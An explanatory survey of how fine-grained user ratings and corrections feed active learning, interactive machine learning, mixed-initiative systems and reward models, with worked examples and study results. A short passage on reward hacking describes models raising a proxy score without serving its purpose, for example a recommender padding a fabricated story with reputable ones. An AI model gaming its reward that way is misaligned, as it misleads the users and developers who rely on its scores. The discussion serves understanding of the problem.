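# Fine-Grained User Feedback in Interactive and Mixed-Initiative Machine Learning: What Users' Ratings Can and Cannot Tell a System About Its Performance

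## How systems learn from the people who use them

A machine-learning system is a program whose behavior comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers train it on data before release, and many keep improving it afterwards with feedback from its users. Users supply some of these labels for free, as when they flag an unwanted email as spam or rate a film on a five-star scale (Settles, 2009, *Active Learning Literature Survey*). Other labels take much more work. Settles notes that marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts. Much of the work in this field aims to get more improvement from less human effort.

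Suppose a news recommender shows a user five stories, one of which is fabricated. The user can score the whole list from 0 to 10, flag the fabricated story, or write that the quotation in its second paragraph is invented. The example comes from *How Fake News Affect Trust* (Heuer and Breiter, 2020), in which students at a German vocational school rated lists of this kind for trust. Heuer and Breiter asked about whole lists because rating stories one at a time would take users a lot of time and effort. They wanted to know how fine-grained such feedback is, because three families of methods depend on feedback from users.

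### Active, interactive and mixed-initiative learning

Active learning is training in which the system chooses which examples a person should label. Its most common form starts with a small set of labeled examples and a large pool of unlabeled ones. The system picks an example from the pool, a person (called the "oracle") labels it, and the system adds it to the training set, retrains, and picks again. Often it picks the example the model is least certain about, so the recommender might show the user one doubtful story and ask whether it is genuine. Statisticians call a version of this idea optimal experimental design. Within machine learning, Settles traces one line of work to Dana Angluin, whose 1988 learner could make up its own examples and request labels for them. In 1994, David Cohn and colleagues had the learner decide whether to ask for a label for each example in a stream, and David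 Lewis and William Gale had it choose examples from a pool.

In interactive machine learning, a user trains a model in small, rapid steps by looking at its output, correcting it and seeing the result. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) cites work from 2001 as an early case. Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen introduced the term to human-computer interaction research in 2003 with Crayons, a program that separates an image's foreground from its background. The user paints a few brushstrokes, sees at once how Crayons divides the rest of the picture, and paints again where it went wrong.

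Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) give the fullest early account of the approach in *Power to the People*. They define interactive machine learning by its updates, which are rapid (the model changes immediately after the user's input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (no single update changes it much). In the traditional workflow, specialists collect data, choose features, and fit and tune a model before going back to the people who know the subject, and by then the model may be drastically different. For example, in one project to group protein structures, the specialists would prepare a grouping, biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small, and the specialists would adjust the grouping for the next meeting. Frustrated by this process, the team wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in one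 sitting.

Because these systems respond quickly, users can watch the output and change what they do next. The user and the system therefore influence each other, and Amershi and colleagues argue that researchers cannot study such a system apart from its users. In one of their cases, a cellist training a program to recognize her gestures discovered from its errors that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

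In a mixed-initiative system, either the user or the machine can start an action, ask a question or make a correction. When Horvitz (1999) wrote *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, some researchers wanted software agents that acted on a user's behalf, and others wanted better tools for users to operate directly. He proposed combining the two and demonstrated this with LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program. LookOut uses the text of an open message to estimate how likely the user is to want an appointment. Depending on that estimate and on the costs and benefits of acting, it does nothing, asks the user, or fills in the appointment itself. The user can also start LookOut with a click, dismiss it, or edit the appointment it drafts.

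One system can fit all three terms, because the first concerns who picks the example, the second how quickly and how far the model changes, and the third who may start an exchange. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, describes image-marking programs in which the system proposes a view, the person chooses where to mark it, and either may move on to another part of the image. He finds it more informative to record who makes each choice than to classify the whole application. Still, active learning typically treats people as labeling oracles while the system controls what they see, as *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) observes, and people do not always accept that role. In an experiment that Amershi and colleagues recount, people teaching a robot found its constant questions annoying. They preferred a version that combined active learning with mixed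 initiative by asking questions only when invited, and the robot learned just as fast.

### How fine or coarse feedback can be

"Fine-grained" can mean several things, and discussions of feedback often don't distinguish between them. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and identified nine dimensions along which human feedback varies. For ratings, the important differences are in the steps on the scale, the unit being rated, and the content of the feedback.

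Rating scales differ in their number of steps. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has two, a star rating has five, and Heuer and Breiter's trust scale has eleven, from 0 to 10. Feedback also differs in the unit it applies to, which can be a whole system, a session with it, a list, a single response, a passage, or one step in a chain of reasoning. In Metz and colleagues' version of this dimension, the unit ranges from a single action to an agent's entire behavior. Feedback differs in content too, depending on how much the user explains. The user may give only a verdict, identify the problem, or supply the fix.

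| What the user does | Steps on the scale | Unit | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the list a thumbs-down | 2 | List | Verdict |
| Scores the list 6 out of 10 | 11 | List | Verdict |
| Flags the third story as bad | 2 | Story | Verdict |
| Writes that a quotation in the third story is invented | No scale | Passage | Problem |
| Supplies what the politician really said | No scale | Passage | Fix |

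The list's 11-point score is thus fine in scale but coarse in unit and content. A user who gives a 6 instead of a 7 is making a fine distinction in degree, but the same 6 could mean that any one of the five stories is fabricated, or that all five are honest but the user found them thin. A 101-point scale would not resolve this ambiguity. An editor who wants to remove the fabricated story would much prefer the flag, even though it has only two values.

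In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measure how much the content of feedback helps a model correct errors. They took good answers to hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had a language model insert a known error into each. They then asked that model and a smaller one to revise the answers, and another model judged whether the error was gone. The smaller model repaired 49 percent of the answers without feedback, about 60 percent when a simulated message said only that something was wrong, 66 percent when the message identified the problem, and 81 percent when it explained the fix. The larger model started at 86 percent and rose in smaller steps to 96 percent. For the smaller model, being told only that something was wrong produced about a third of the improvement that an explanation of the fix did. That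 message also referred to a single answer that did contain an error, whereas a low score for a list of recommendations covers several items and does not guarantee that any of them is wrong.

### What users do and what they report

Users give explicit feedback deliberately, such as a score, a flag or a correction. Implicit feedback is what a system infers from behavior that had another purpose, such as a click or the time spent reading. Implicit feedback is attractive because people seldom give explicit feedback. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 crowd workers as they read chatbot answers. Adding these signals raised a preference-prediction model's accuracy from 55 to 64 percent. The drawback is that somebody has to interpret the behavior, and a reader may linger over a fabricated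 story because it is convincing or because it is absurd.

Chat messages can fall between explicit and implicit feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, classify a user's next message as implicit feedback when it rephrases the request or points out a mistake. The user is usually trying to get a better answer and only incidentally grades the last one, but the message can be as detailed as any explicit correction.

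Trust differs from reliance in a similar way. Heuer and Breiter cite John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the attitude of someone pursuing a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability, but adopt the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view of trust as a way to cope with risk, complexity and a lack of understanding. That view suits news because no reader can audit the whole chain of journalists, publishers, platforms and algorithms behind a list of stories. In a trust rating, users report their own trust on a scale. Reliance is what they do with the output, such as believing a story, sharing it or not checking it. Trust often guides reliance, but a reader may report a trust of 8 and still verify every story, or report a 3 and share a fabricated one. Researchers call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with how often the system is right. When trust is poorly calibrated, a trust rating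 is better evidence about the user than about the system.

### From ratings to a changed model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often learn from ratings indirectly, through a reward model, which is trained on human feedback to predict how people would rate an output. Lambert (2025) describes the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. (If they give scores instead, developers can treat the higher-scored response as the pick.) The reward model assigns each response a number, r, and the Bradley-Terry model converts two of these numbers into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal numbers give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to raise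 the probability of the choices people made, by minimizing the average of −log P over all the comparisons. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them without human involvement, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error toward a higher score) makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of an output or system earned a good or bad rating. Given only the score of 6 for the list, a training method can only mark all five stories down together, and it will be wrong about four of them. Over many lists, those containing stories from a fabricating site might score lower on average, but only if users notice the fabrications. Comparisons have the same weakness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the label records which response won but not the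 qualities that decided it, so the reward model has to rely on statistical patterns across similar examples and tends to pick up surface features. One remedy is to label smaller units. Lambert describes process reward models, which developers train on labels for every step of a chain of reasoning, though this requires far more labeling.

A reward model that has learned surface features is open to reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that don't serve its purpose. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which the behavior must raise the proxy reward (the score in use) and also lower the true reward (the one developers would be happy to maximize). Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace the problem to compressing truthfulness, helpfulness and safety into one number, so that very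 different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can get the same score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that human raters contribute too, since they may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A recommender trained on list scores could learn to surround a fabricated story with four from well-known newspapers. If users then scored the list higher, the change would register as an improvement in training.

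### Three uses of a rating

Whether a coarse rating is good enough depends on its purpose. The first use is to measure how good a system is. If ten thousand users score lists from an old version of the recommender and ten thousand score lists from a new one, the averages can show which version people prefer, even though nobody knows which stories affected the scores. Averaging largely cancels out individual mistakes, but not a bias that all the users share. If most of them miss the fabricated story, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

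Locating errors requires more specific feedback. To repair the recommender, developers need to know that the third story was the bad one, and preferably why. What the feedback applies to and what it says therefore matter more here than how many points the rating scale has.

A rating can also guide how the system treats the user who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues collected complaints and corrections from real conversations with chatbots. In one, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan. That preference is useful for answering that user, but it is no reason to make every pasta recipe vegan. A model they used to sort the feedback classified only 48 percent of it as applicable to everyone who asks the same question, and a human checker agreed with 86 percent of a sample of its classifications. Similarly, a trust rating of 3 from a reader who distrusts all online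 news is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the list, but it may be a good reason to show that reader the sources behind each story.

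## Active learning, where the system chooses what to ask

Active learning is useful when examples are easy to collect but labeling them takes a lot of work. A news recommender can collect 10,000 stories overnight, but somebody has to check whether each one is genuine. The system therefore scores each story in the unlabeled pool by how useful it estimates a label would be, and requests a label for the top-scoring one. After each answer it retrains the model and scores the pool again, because the answer may have changed which story is most useful to label.

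Settles illustrates the benefit of active learning with 400 points in two overlapping clusters. A model trained on 30 randomly chosen labels classified 70 percent of the remaining points correctly, while one trained on 30 labels chosen close to the model's dividing line reached 90 percent. Most of the random labels fell far from the line, where labels did little to improve the model. The gap was smaller on a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, where 30 labels chosen this way gave 81 percent accuracy and 30 random ones gave 73 percent.

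### Rules for choosing the next question

The most common rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the example the model is least sure about. Three measures of uncertainty are common. Let P(y|x) be the probability the model gives to label y for example x, and let y₁ and y₂ be its two most probable labels.

- Least confidence picks the example with the largest 1 − P(y₁|x).
- Margin sampling picks the example with the smallest P(y₁|x) − P(y₂|x).
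- Entropy sampling picks the example with the largest −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x), summed over all labels.

With only two labels, all three pick the example whose probability is closest to 50 percent. With three labels they can each pick a different one:

| Story | Genuine | Fabricated | Satire | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
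| B | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 1.48 |
| C | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 1.42 |

Least confidence sampling picks story C because its top label has the lowest probability, but it doesn't account for how the remaining probability is divided. Margin sampling picks A because its top two labels are almost tied. It uses only those two labels, which matters when there are hundreds. Entropy sampling picks B because its probability is spread most widely, even though one label is already clearly the most likely. Settles suggests entropy when the goal is accurate probabilities and the other two when the goal is fewer misclassified examples. Experiments comparing the three methods have had mixed results.

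Uncertainty sampling also tends to pick outliers. A garbled story in two languages may be the most uncertain item in the pool, but its label would reveal little about the other 9,999. One remedy is to multiply each story's uncertainty by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. Uncertainty sampling's reliance on the model's confidence is a harder problem. If the model classifies a fabricating site as honest with high confidence, the system will not ask about that site's stories.

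Query by committee trains several models on the same labels and picks the example on which they disagree most. One measure of disagreement is vote entropy, −Σ (V(y)/C) log (V(y)/C), where C is the number of models and V(y) is the number that choose label y. With four models, the vote entropy is 1 bit for a two-to-two split, 0.81 for a three-to-one split, and 0 for a unanimous vote. Committees of two or three models have worked well in practice.

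A committee can help distinguish a lack of data from real ambiguity. If every model gives a story a 50 percent chance of being fabricated, the story may be a borderline case. But if half give 95 percent and half give 5 percent, a label would show which half is wrong. Vote entropy can miss this difference because it counts only each model's top label. Another measure compares the full probabilities by averaging Σ P_c(y|x) log [P_c(y|x) / P_avg(y|x)] over the models, where P_c is one model's probability and P_avg is the committee's average. It is 0 in the first case and about 0.71 bits in the second. Committees fail when their members are too similar, because they make the same mistakes and do not disagree. They can also waste questions on outliers.

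Expected error reduction estimates how much an answer would help with all the other examples. It picks the x with the smallest value of

Σ_y P(y|x) × Σ_u [1 − P′(ŷ|u)],

where u runs over the unlabeled pool, P′ comes from a model retrained as if x had label y, and ŷ is that model's top label for u. In other words, the system tries out each possible answer, retrains, adds up the doubt that remains across the pool, and weights the total by how likely that answer is. This avoids most outliers, because labeling one does little for the rest. However, with 10,000 stories and two labels, it takes 20,000 retrainings to choose a single question, so researchers usually test only a sample of the pool. The rule also measures the model's estimate of its own error, and an answer that only made the model overconfident would look like an improvement.

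### Finding a cut-off with answers and with scores

Suppose the recommender gives stories suspicion values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every story above some unknown cut-off is fabricated. The recommender has to find the cut-off to within 0.001. If it gets labels for randomly chosen stories, only the nearest labelled story on each side of the cut-off matters. It needs on the order of 1,000 labels to bring those two stories within about 0.001 of each other.

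An active learner can use binary search. It asks about a story at 0.5, and if that story is fabricated, the cut-off must be lower, so it asks about one at 0.25. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers shrink it to 1/1,024 of its original width. Settles explains that reaching an error of ε generally takes on the order of 1/ε labels with random labeling and on the order of log(1/ε) with binary search. Reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many random labels but only three or four more questions. This is close to a best case, and for some classifiers with more dimensions, active learning may need as many labels as random choice.

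Now suppose the user never labels a story and only scores the whole classifier from 0 to 10, giving one point for every 10 percent of stories it gets right. If the true cut-off is 0.3, a classifier with its cut-off at 0 labels every story fabricated, gets about 70 percent of them right, and scores 7. From that score alone, the system could infer that the true cut-off is near 0.3, so coarse scores are informative at the start.

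Scores become much less useful as the classifier improves. If the correct cut-off is 0.3, a cut-off of 0.4 gets a 9, while 0.31 and 0.301 get 9.9 and 9.99, which both round to 10. A 9 also doesn't show which way to move the cut-off, since 0.2 would get the same score. If the user were perfectly consistent, the system could still search for the exact point at which the score changes from 9 to 10. But if scores vary by a point between occasions, that point is hard to locate. One point corresponds to a shift of 0.1 in the cut-off, a hundred times the error the system is trying to remove, so the system would have to average a great many scores to reduce the noise enough. A correct yes-or-no answer about a well-chosen story, by contrast, halves the range of possible cut-offs on the tenth question as well as the first.

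### When the labeler is a person

Binary search assumes an oracle that is always right. If the person wrongly calls the story at 0.5 genuine, the system asks its other nine questions in the wrong half and settles near 0.5, an error of 0.2. A person who mislabels 5 percent of stories has a 40 percent chance of making at least one mistake in ten answers. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer lowers the chance of at least one wrong majority to about 7 percent. This takes 30 answers, still far fewer than 1,000.

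This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely everywhere. In practice, people make more mistakes on borderline cases, which are the ones an active learner selects most often. Settles notes that some examples are hard for anyone to label, and that people also get distracted and tired. A question may even have no right answer. In 1992, Lang and Baum had a system generate images of handwritten characters for people to label, and many were hybrids that nobody could recognize.

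People may also decline to answer. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) analyzes a labeler who errs and abstains more often near the cut-off. The algorithm asks repeatedly for labels a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the current interval. If the labeler abstains clearly less often at the quarter point than in the middle, the cut-off must be closer to the middle than to the quarter point, so the algorithm discards the first quarter of the interval. It makes the same comparison at the other end, and it also uses the labels when they show a clear majority.

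The savings can be very large in theory. Suppose people answer with probability Δ at a small distance Δ from the cut-off, and their answers are wrong with probability one half minus Δ. For an error of 0.001, an earlier algorithm needs on the order of a billion questions, while the one that uses abstentions needs on the order of a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The advantage disappears if the abstention rate is flat around the cut-off. If people skip 68 percent of the questions everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, their abstentions don't help locate the cut-off within that range.

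In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023) found that time pressure made labels worse when 18 volunteers labeled pictures of cats and dogs. The volunteers had four seconds to label one, three, six or nine images at a time. In one condition they saw every image, and in the other only those the model was unsure about. The system preselected its own guess and recorded it as the volunteer's label unless the volunteer changed it, so any mistake the volunteer had no time to fix went into the training data.

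With one or three images, the models learned about as well from people as from a simulated labeler that was always right. With nine, people's labels were much less accurate, and the models learned clearly less well from them than from the simulated labeler. Selective display helped under this pressure, but it made little difference or was slightly worse when people had time to label everything. It showed 62 percent of the images, mostly choosing well which ones the model needed help with. The model's accuracy was 64 percent on the images shown and 85 percent on those hidden.

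The best way to select examples may also depend on the annotator's expertise. Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, timed two linguists labeling the parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. One had worked extensively on Uspanteko and was a native speaker of a related language, while the other was new to it and used a dictionary. Each completed 56 rounds of 60 clauses, divided among six conditions that combined sequential, random or uncertainty-based selection with or without suggested labels from the model. The expert did best with uncertainty-based selection and gained little from the suggestions. The newcomer did best with random selection and suggestions, perhaps because the clauses the model was uncertain about were too hard. The study had only one linguist of each kind, so other differences between the two could also explain the results.

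Baldridge and Palmer also show that counting labels can exaggerate the benefit of active learning. In simulations on Uspanteko, uncertainty sampling reduced error by 7.9 percent relative to random selection for the same number of clauses, but by only 4.6 percent for the same number of word parts, because it tended to choose longer clauses. Uncertain items can also take longer to label. In an experiment with animal photographs in *dopanim* (2024), the images that uncertainty sampling chose had taken people almost a second longer on average. Tomanek and Hahn's *Annotation Time Stamps* (2010) found that active learning still beat random selection when effort was measured in time, but by less than when it was measured in words. Neither measure includes the effect of interrupting someone who is doing something else.

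### Choosing which responses to compare

For a chatbot's reward model, the item to label is usually a pair of responses to the same prompt. The loop is the same, and the simplest rule is again to ask about the pair whose predicted preference is closest to 50 percent. But a prediction can be near 50 percent because the two responses are nearly identical, and then the user's answer is close to random.

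A more careful rule uses Fisher information, which measures how much an answer would narrow down the model's parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this rule for a reward model that scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. If d is the difference between two responses' features and P is the predicted probability that the user prefers the first, comparing them adds P(1 − P)·d·dᵀ to the Fisher information. P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50 percent, and d·dᵀ is zero when the responses have identical features. The system picks the set of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the summed information, which favors pairs that differ in ways earlier questions have not covered.

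The choice of annotator can also matter. A 2026 statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes models that give each annotator a reliability value, so the system can choose the comparison and the annotator together.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report the largest gains. Their system at Google DeepMind writes sixteen responses to each prompt, uses a committee of 100 reward model variants to predict the preference for every pair, and asks about the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a prompt asking for the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral". With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched a conventional method that used 200,000. Selection accounts for only part of this tenfold saving,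 because the system also updated its models after every 64 prompts, while the conventional method collected all its comparisons on responses from the original model. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for active selection over random choice. The study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The active method chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in predicted reward. Across four models with up to 7 billion parameters and tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction-following, it gave no reliable gain in how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle took about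 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With one of the judges, random selection lowered that model's score on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points because some runs collapsed, while active selection barely changed it.

The selection rule can matter more than whether selection is active or random. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected responses from 30 language models and tested several rules for choosing one pair of responses to compare per prompt. They then used the resulting comparisons to fine-tune a language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the language model and measured on one benchmark for the reward model.

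| How the system chose the pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always the same large and small model | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Selecting pairs by uncertainty worked worse than random selection for fine-tuning and no better for reward modeling, where Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 2 points as noise. They attribute this to language models learning more from a clear contrast between a good and a bad response than from two responses of similar quality. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for a large gap between the responses produced better language models than training on 60,000 random pairs. The fixed pairing needed no labels and worked well for fine-tuning, but its lack of variety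 produced a poor reward model.

Oh and colleagues also favored large gaps but found little benefit. One likely reason is that they drew both responses from the model in training, whereas responses from a pool of 30 models differ much more in quality. *ActiveDPO* (2025) raises the further problem that as a reward model improves, the pairs with large gaps are increasingly ones it already ranks correctly. It also finds that selection methods perform more alike with larger models, and predicts the same for very noisy data. Careful selection is more useful when the budget is tight, according to *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025).

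Active selection can therefore beat random selection for language models, sometimes by a wide margin, but selecting by uncertainty alone is unreliable. The studies by Asghari, Oh, Melikidze and their colleagues all used AI models to choose the preferred response. These models don't get tired or slow down on difficult pairs, so the savings could be smaller with human labelers.

### The answer active learning needs

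Active learning requires an answer about a particular item that the system selected, but the answer can be very simple. A yes or no was enough to find the cut-off, and a comparison of two responses has only two outcomes. A correction that a user volunteers may be more detailed, but the user chooses what it is about.

The system can also ask about a group of items. Settles describes multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a group, and the group counts as positive if at least one of its members is positive. The recommender could ask whether a list of five stories contains a fabricated one. A correct "no" would rule out fabrication in all five. A "yes" wouldn't show which stories are fabricated, but the system could then ask about the most doubtful one by itself. A score of 6 for the same list would be ambiguous and could at most give the system a reason to ask.

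## Interactive machine learning, where users correct and explain

In interactive machine learning, the user chooses what to correct, usually after spotting a mistake. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) describes Crayons, a painting program for interface designers who want a camera to follow a hand or a laser dot but know nothing about image processing. To make a hand tracker, the designer defines two "crayons", one for skin and one for background, and paints a few strokes of each on a photograph. Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels, applies it to the whole photograph, and shows the result as a transparent layer on top. In the paper's example, the first classifier labeled too much of the picture as background. The designer painted more skin where it had failed, and the next classifier found most of the hand but labeled some of the background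 as skin. Another round of painting produced a usable skin classifier.

Designers need to see the effect of each correction quickly, so Fails and Olsen aimed to retrain the classifier in one to three seconds. A training set could contain 200,000 painted pixels with 150 features each (numbers such as a pixel's redness or the total brightness of the square around it). Neural networks were too slow, so Fails and Olsen used decision trees, which classify a pixel by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. To save more time, they tried thresholds only in the middle 20 percent of each feature's values. These trees learned less well from the same data, but designers could correct them so quickly that they still reached a good classifier sooner.

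Five users trained classifiers until 98 percent of the pixels matched the researchers' hand-assigned labels. On average this took 39 seconds for a laser dot, about a minute for a robot car, two and a half minutes for paper cards, and just over five minutes for skin. Users who painted a little and checked the result often finished sooner than those who painted a lot between checks. The test used the same pictures the users painted on, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers would work in a different room.

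### A ladder of feedback

A brushstroke supplies the correct label for the pixels it covers. Users can also supply less or more information than a correct label. The table lists five kinds of feedback, from least to most detailed, for a recommender that sorts stories into genuine, fabricated and satire.

| What the user supplies | Example | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | "This label is wrong" | Lowers the probability of that label |
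| Correct label | "This story is satire" | New training example |
| Important features | "'Miracle' is a sign of fabrication" | Higher weight for the word, or a constraint on its weight |
| Corrected explanation | "The page footer is irrelevant" | Altered copies of the story, or a penalty for using the footer |
| Changed rule | "If nobody can trace the quotation, label the story fabricated" | Direct edit to the model |

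When there are two possible labels, a user who marks one wrong also reveals the correct one. With three, two possibilities remain, and training can only lower the probability of the rejected label y, for instance by minimizing −log(1 − P(y|x)). A correct label becomes an ordinary training example, but the model must still learn which of the story's several hundred words justified it, which is the credit assignment problem again.

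Feedback about features helps with that problem. The mechanism is easiest to see in naive Bayes, a simple text classifier. It multiplies the overall probability of a label by the probability of each word in the story given that label, and picks the label with the highest product. It estimates the word probabilities from counts:

P(word | label) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

F is the number of times the word occurs in training stories with that label. The number p, usually 1, keeps a word's probability above zero when the word has never occurred with a label. The sums run over the whole vocabulary.

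Suppose the vocabulary has 50 words, the fabricated and genuine training stories contain 950 words each, and "miracle" occurs once in each set. The word's probability is 2/1,000 under both labels, so it doesn't help the model tell them apart. If a user raises p for "miracle" under "fabricated" from 1 to 9, its probability under that label becomes 10/1,008, about five times as high as under "genuine". With satire ruled out, a short story that contains the word and had a 50 percent chance of being fabricated according to the model now has a little over an 80 percent chance. With labels alone, the same change would take at least eight more occurrences of "miracle" in fabricated stories.

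A constraint is a condition that the model must satisfy during training, such as that "miracle" must be more probable in fabricated stories than in genuine ones. Corrected explanations usually concern something the model should ignore. For a model with continuous inputs, such as an image classifier, one method adds a penalty to the error that training minimizes:

λ Σ_j (∂ log P(ŷ|x) / ∂x_j)²

Here j runs over the parts of the input that the user marked as irrelevant, ŷ is the predicted label, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures how much the prediction would change if part j changed slightly, so the penalty is zero when small changes to those parts do not change the prediction.

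If the model consists of readable rules, the user can change its behavior without supplying any examples. *Editable XAI* (2026) presents CoExplain, a system in which users edit the decision logic they see in an explanation and the model's behavior changes accordingly. (XAI stands for explainable AI.)

### What users suggest when they see a model's reasons

In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) studied what feedback people would give if nothing restricted them. They gave printed emails and pens to 13 students with no computer science background. The emails came from an employee of the energy company Enron, and two algorithms had sorted them into four folders with 60 and 75 percent accuracy. Each printout explained the choice of folder with a rule, a list of keywords or a similar email. The researchers asked the students to help make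 the predictions as good as possible.

The students made 331 suggestions. Of these, 53 percent were about which words the system should use, and 12 percent were about how much weight a word should have. Some students wanted the system to process the text differently, or to treat a first and last name as a unit. Others pointed to relationships outside the text. One student, for example, wanted a message filed under company news because the chairman had sent it. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that the two algorithms could incorporate about half of the suggestions. These concerned words, weights and word combinations, and relied only on knowledge of English or common sense.

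Some of the criticism was about the explanation rather than the classifier. One student complained that "points" was the only keyword shown. The classifier had used every word in the message, but the explanation listed only the strongest words that the message shared with a similar one. A system that treated this complaint as a correction to the model would change the classifier when it was the explanation that needed fixing.

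Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, tried two ways of adding the students' word suggestions to naive Bayes. They used two of the folders, with 50 training emails, 11 from the set the students had worked on, and 371 for testing. The first method, which used constraints, dropped every word a student had rejected and required a positive weight for every word a student had promoted. It also required each promoted word to predict the folder better than the ten most informative words the student had not chosen.

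The second method, user co-training, treats a student's keywords as a second classifier. For each unsorted email, it scores each folder by counting how many of the folder's keywords appear and multiplying the count by naive Bayes's confidence in that folder. It then picks the ten emails whose highest-scoring folder has the largest lead over the next, adds them to the training set labeled with that folder, and retrains.

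When students had seen keyword explanations, naive Bayes averaged 64 percent accuracy with their folder corrections alone, 59 percent with constraints and 77 percent with user co-training. Constraints often added nothing because students chose words the model had already learned, such as "enron" for company news. Some constraints also forced the model into poor settings. When students had seen similar emails instead of keywords, the gain from co-training was small and not statistically significant.

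The 77 percent accuracy is barely above the 76 percent that a program would have scored by putting every email in one folder, since 283 of the 371 test emails belonged there. The largest gains came from four students whose folder corrections alone had produced a classifier with 44 percent accuracy. The keywords may mainly have helped classifiers that had learned a poor balance between the two folders from very few labels.

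Both tests replayed feedback that students had given on paper. In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008) had 43 students correct a live email program that used user co-training, and obtained logs from 30 of them. In a session of up to 40 minutes, the average student added 38 keywords, deleted 38 and changed the weights of 40. For 60 percent of the students, the resulting classifier beat one trained on the correct folders for the same emails without keyword feedback. The effect ranged from a 54 percent gain to a 46 percent loss. Students who spent longer between filing emails tended to get more accurate classifiers.

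The live program was also unstable because it had so little training data. In one test, adding a 51st training email made the classifier misfile almost every message from a folder it had mostly handled correctly. The program highlighted emails in red when their predicted folder changed, and 12 of the 43 students complained that a small change could turn most of the inbox red. Sixteen complained of the opposite, that the program learned too little from what they told it.

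### Explaining compared with labeling

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) compared feedback on features with plain labeling. Their program, EluciDebug, sorts messages about hockey and baseball with naive Bayes. It shows which words led to each prediction and how strongly, with a bar for every word it uses. Users can add or remove words, and drag the bars up or down to change p in the formula above. As the user labels more messages, F grows and a fixed p would matter less, so EluciDebug adjusts p to keep the user's advice equally strong.

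The researchers gave 77 people 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible, starting from ten labeled messages and 1,185 unlabeled ones. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations that only let them label messages. The table gives the averages. F1 combines precision (the share of messages assigned to a topic that belong there) and recall (the share of that topic's messages that the classifier finds) and has a maximum of 1.

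| | Labels only | Labels and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labeled | 182 | 47 |
| Changes to words | None possible | 61 |
| F1 with the program's selected words | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words in the labeled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

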